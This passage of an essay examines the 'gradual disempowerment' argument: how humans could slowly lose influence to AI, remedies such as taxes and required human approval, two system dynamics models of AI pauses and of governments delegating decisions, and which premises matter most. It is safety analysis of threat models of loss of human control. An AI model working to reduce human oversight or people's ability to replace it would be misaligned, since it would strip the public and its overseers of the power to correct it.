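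Governments would still have courts, police and control over the electricity supply. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that a few dozen people run the leading countries and AI companies, and that it is unclear why they would let themselves lose control. They could get truthful advice from AI and would have few others to coordinate with. This is a strong objection to the idea that *everyone* loses influence, but they could keep their own power and do little to restore anyone else's.

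A better answer is to act while voters still have leverage. They could adopt a tax on AI profits that rises automatically as labour's share of income falls, or require a person's approval for certain decisions. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measures of both kinds, as well as AI delegates to represent people's interests, but they say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the loss of human influence. thezvi thinks that stopping companies from using AI would be harder than stopping them from developing it, because many more people would have to cooperate. A legislature can also repeal an automatic rule once it hurts, as Congress did with its formula for doctors' fees.

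The claim that no possible remedy will work is very strong, and examples of weak remedies cannot establish it. It is also the premise of the argument that people have the best chance of making false.

### Two models

A team at the 2026 AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme, built a system dynamics model of what it would take to pause AI development. Its main loops run as follows:

- More capable AI helps to produce still more capable AI.
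- It also speeds up safety research, but the two compete for resources.
- Harm from AI makes the public angry, and the anger leads to rules that limit AI.
- Activists strengthen the link between harm and rules, while companies weaken it.

The team found that each step between an incident and a binding limit weakens and delays the response. A law that only requires companies to report incidents may therefore be more useful than it looks, if it helps the government respond sooner.

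They also built a much smaller model of a growing capacity *C* and a limit *L* that chases it. The following equations reproduce the behaviour they describe:

*C*′ = *a*·(*C* − *L*) and *L*′ = *c*·(*C* − *L*)

The gap *C* − *L* grows at rate *a* − *c*. If *c* is greater than *a*, the limit responds more strongly than the capacity grows, so the gap closes and the capacity levels off. If the two are equal, the capacity grows linearly, and if *c* is smaller, it grows exponentially.

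These equations have no delay. If the limit responds to an old reading of the gap, the gap follows the central bank's equation for inflation, with *a* in place of *p* and *c* in place of *k*. The team suggests that a public overreaction could make up for the force the correction loses along the way, but with a delay it could also make matters worse.

The full model helps organise ideas but cannot forecast anything. It scales every quantity from 0 to 1 and treats sudden scandals as a steady rate of incidents. The team reconsidered its logic when it produced a result they found implausible, so its agreement with their expectations is not independent evidence. They have not yet tested how much the results depend on the chosen numbers. The model also concerns limits on AI's abilities, and it addresses lost influence mainly through lobbying, with the industry gaining more power to prevent a pause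 as society depends more on AI.

Sahoo models the loss of influence more directly. *Policy myopia* is the habit of favouring visible crises over slow dangers. In Sahoo's account, AI systems that compete for attention make this habit worse, governments hand more decisions to AI to keep up, and officials lose the ability to judge for themselves. If *C* is that ability and *D* is the share of decisions they hand over, then

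*C*(next year) = *C*(this year)·(1 − δ·*D* − α)

Sahoo sets δ at 0.08 and α at 0.09, and α applies only when people leave their ability unused. If they hand over everything and never practise, they lose 17 per cent of their ability a year, and half of it in under four years. If they hand over half and keep practising, they take 17 years to lose that much.

In Sahoo's simulations, governments pass a point of no return after 15 to 20 years, or after 8 to 50 years with other parameter values. Registers for challenging AI decisions, and rules that direct attention to serious problems, delay this point to 25 to 35 years. Only deeper changes prevent it, such as protected budgets for long-term work and decisions that people must make themselves.

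The equation guarantees that this threshold exists in every scenario, which Sahoo counts as a robust finding. Nothing in the equation can make *C* rise, so *C* eventually falls below any threshold unless people delegate nothing. If governments also rebuilt 5 per cent of the original ability each year through training, *C* would settle at about 29 per cent, even with the full loss of 17 per cent. Sahoo's equation does not address whether that would be enough.

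The data are also weak. Sahoo reports that American federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, and from about 86 to 52 per cent of all federal spending. But the government spent about $2.7 trillion in 2007, so $150 billion was around 5 per cent of the total. Sahoo acknowledges other limits, including reliance on a single country and uncertain rates of loss. The model is useful for showing how lost skills could make correction harder, but its dates deserve little weight.

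### Which premises matter most

The five premises do different work, so the argument changes in a different way if each one fails.

| If it is false that | Then |
|---|---|
| the loss reinforces itself | influence may settle at a lower level, and people have time to rebuild it |
| the loss is fast compared with politics | ordinary laws can arrive in time |
| people's power to correct it shrinks | a late response costs more but can still work |
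| the warning is weak | people notice sooner, but still need years to negotiate and enforce a remedy |
| nothing faster makes up for the delay | quick responses or earlier rules protect people until slower ones take effect |

The conclusion depends least on the warning being weak. Governments recognised the danger of climate change in 1992, but the rest of the response was still slow. The conclusion depends most on people losing the power to restore their influence. If they kept that power, AI could still do great harm during the delay, but people could repair much of it afterwards, as they did after the early Industrial Revolution.

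The argument's premises are not independent, so the probability that they are all true can't be found by multiplying their separate probabilities. If people lose the power to correct the loss of influence, that loss is also more likely to reinforce itself, and quick responses are more likely to fail. Someone who thought four of the premises were each 70 per cent likely would therefore be wrong to conclude that there was only a 24 per cent chance of all four being true.

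The argument also assumes that people should want their influence back. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that people govern badly in many ways, and that an AI that really shared their interests might do better. But people who handed decisions to such an AI would need some way to check that it still shared their interests, and enough power to replace it if it didn't.
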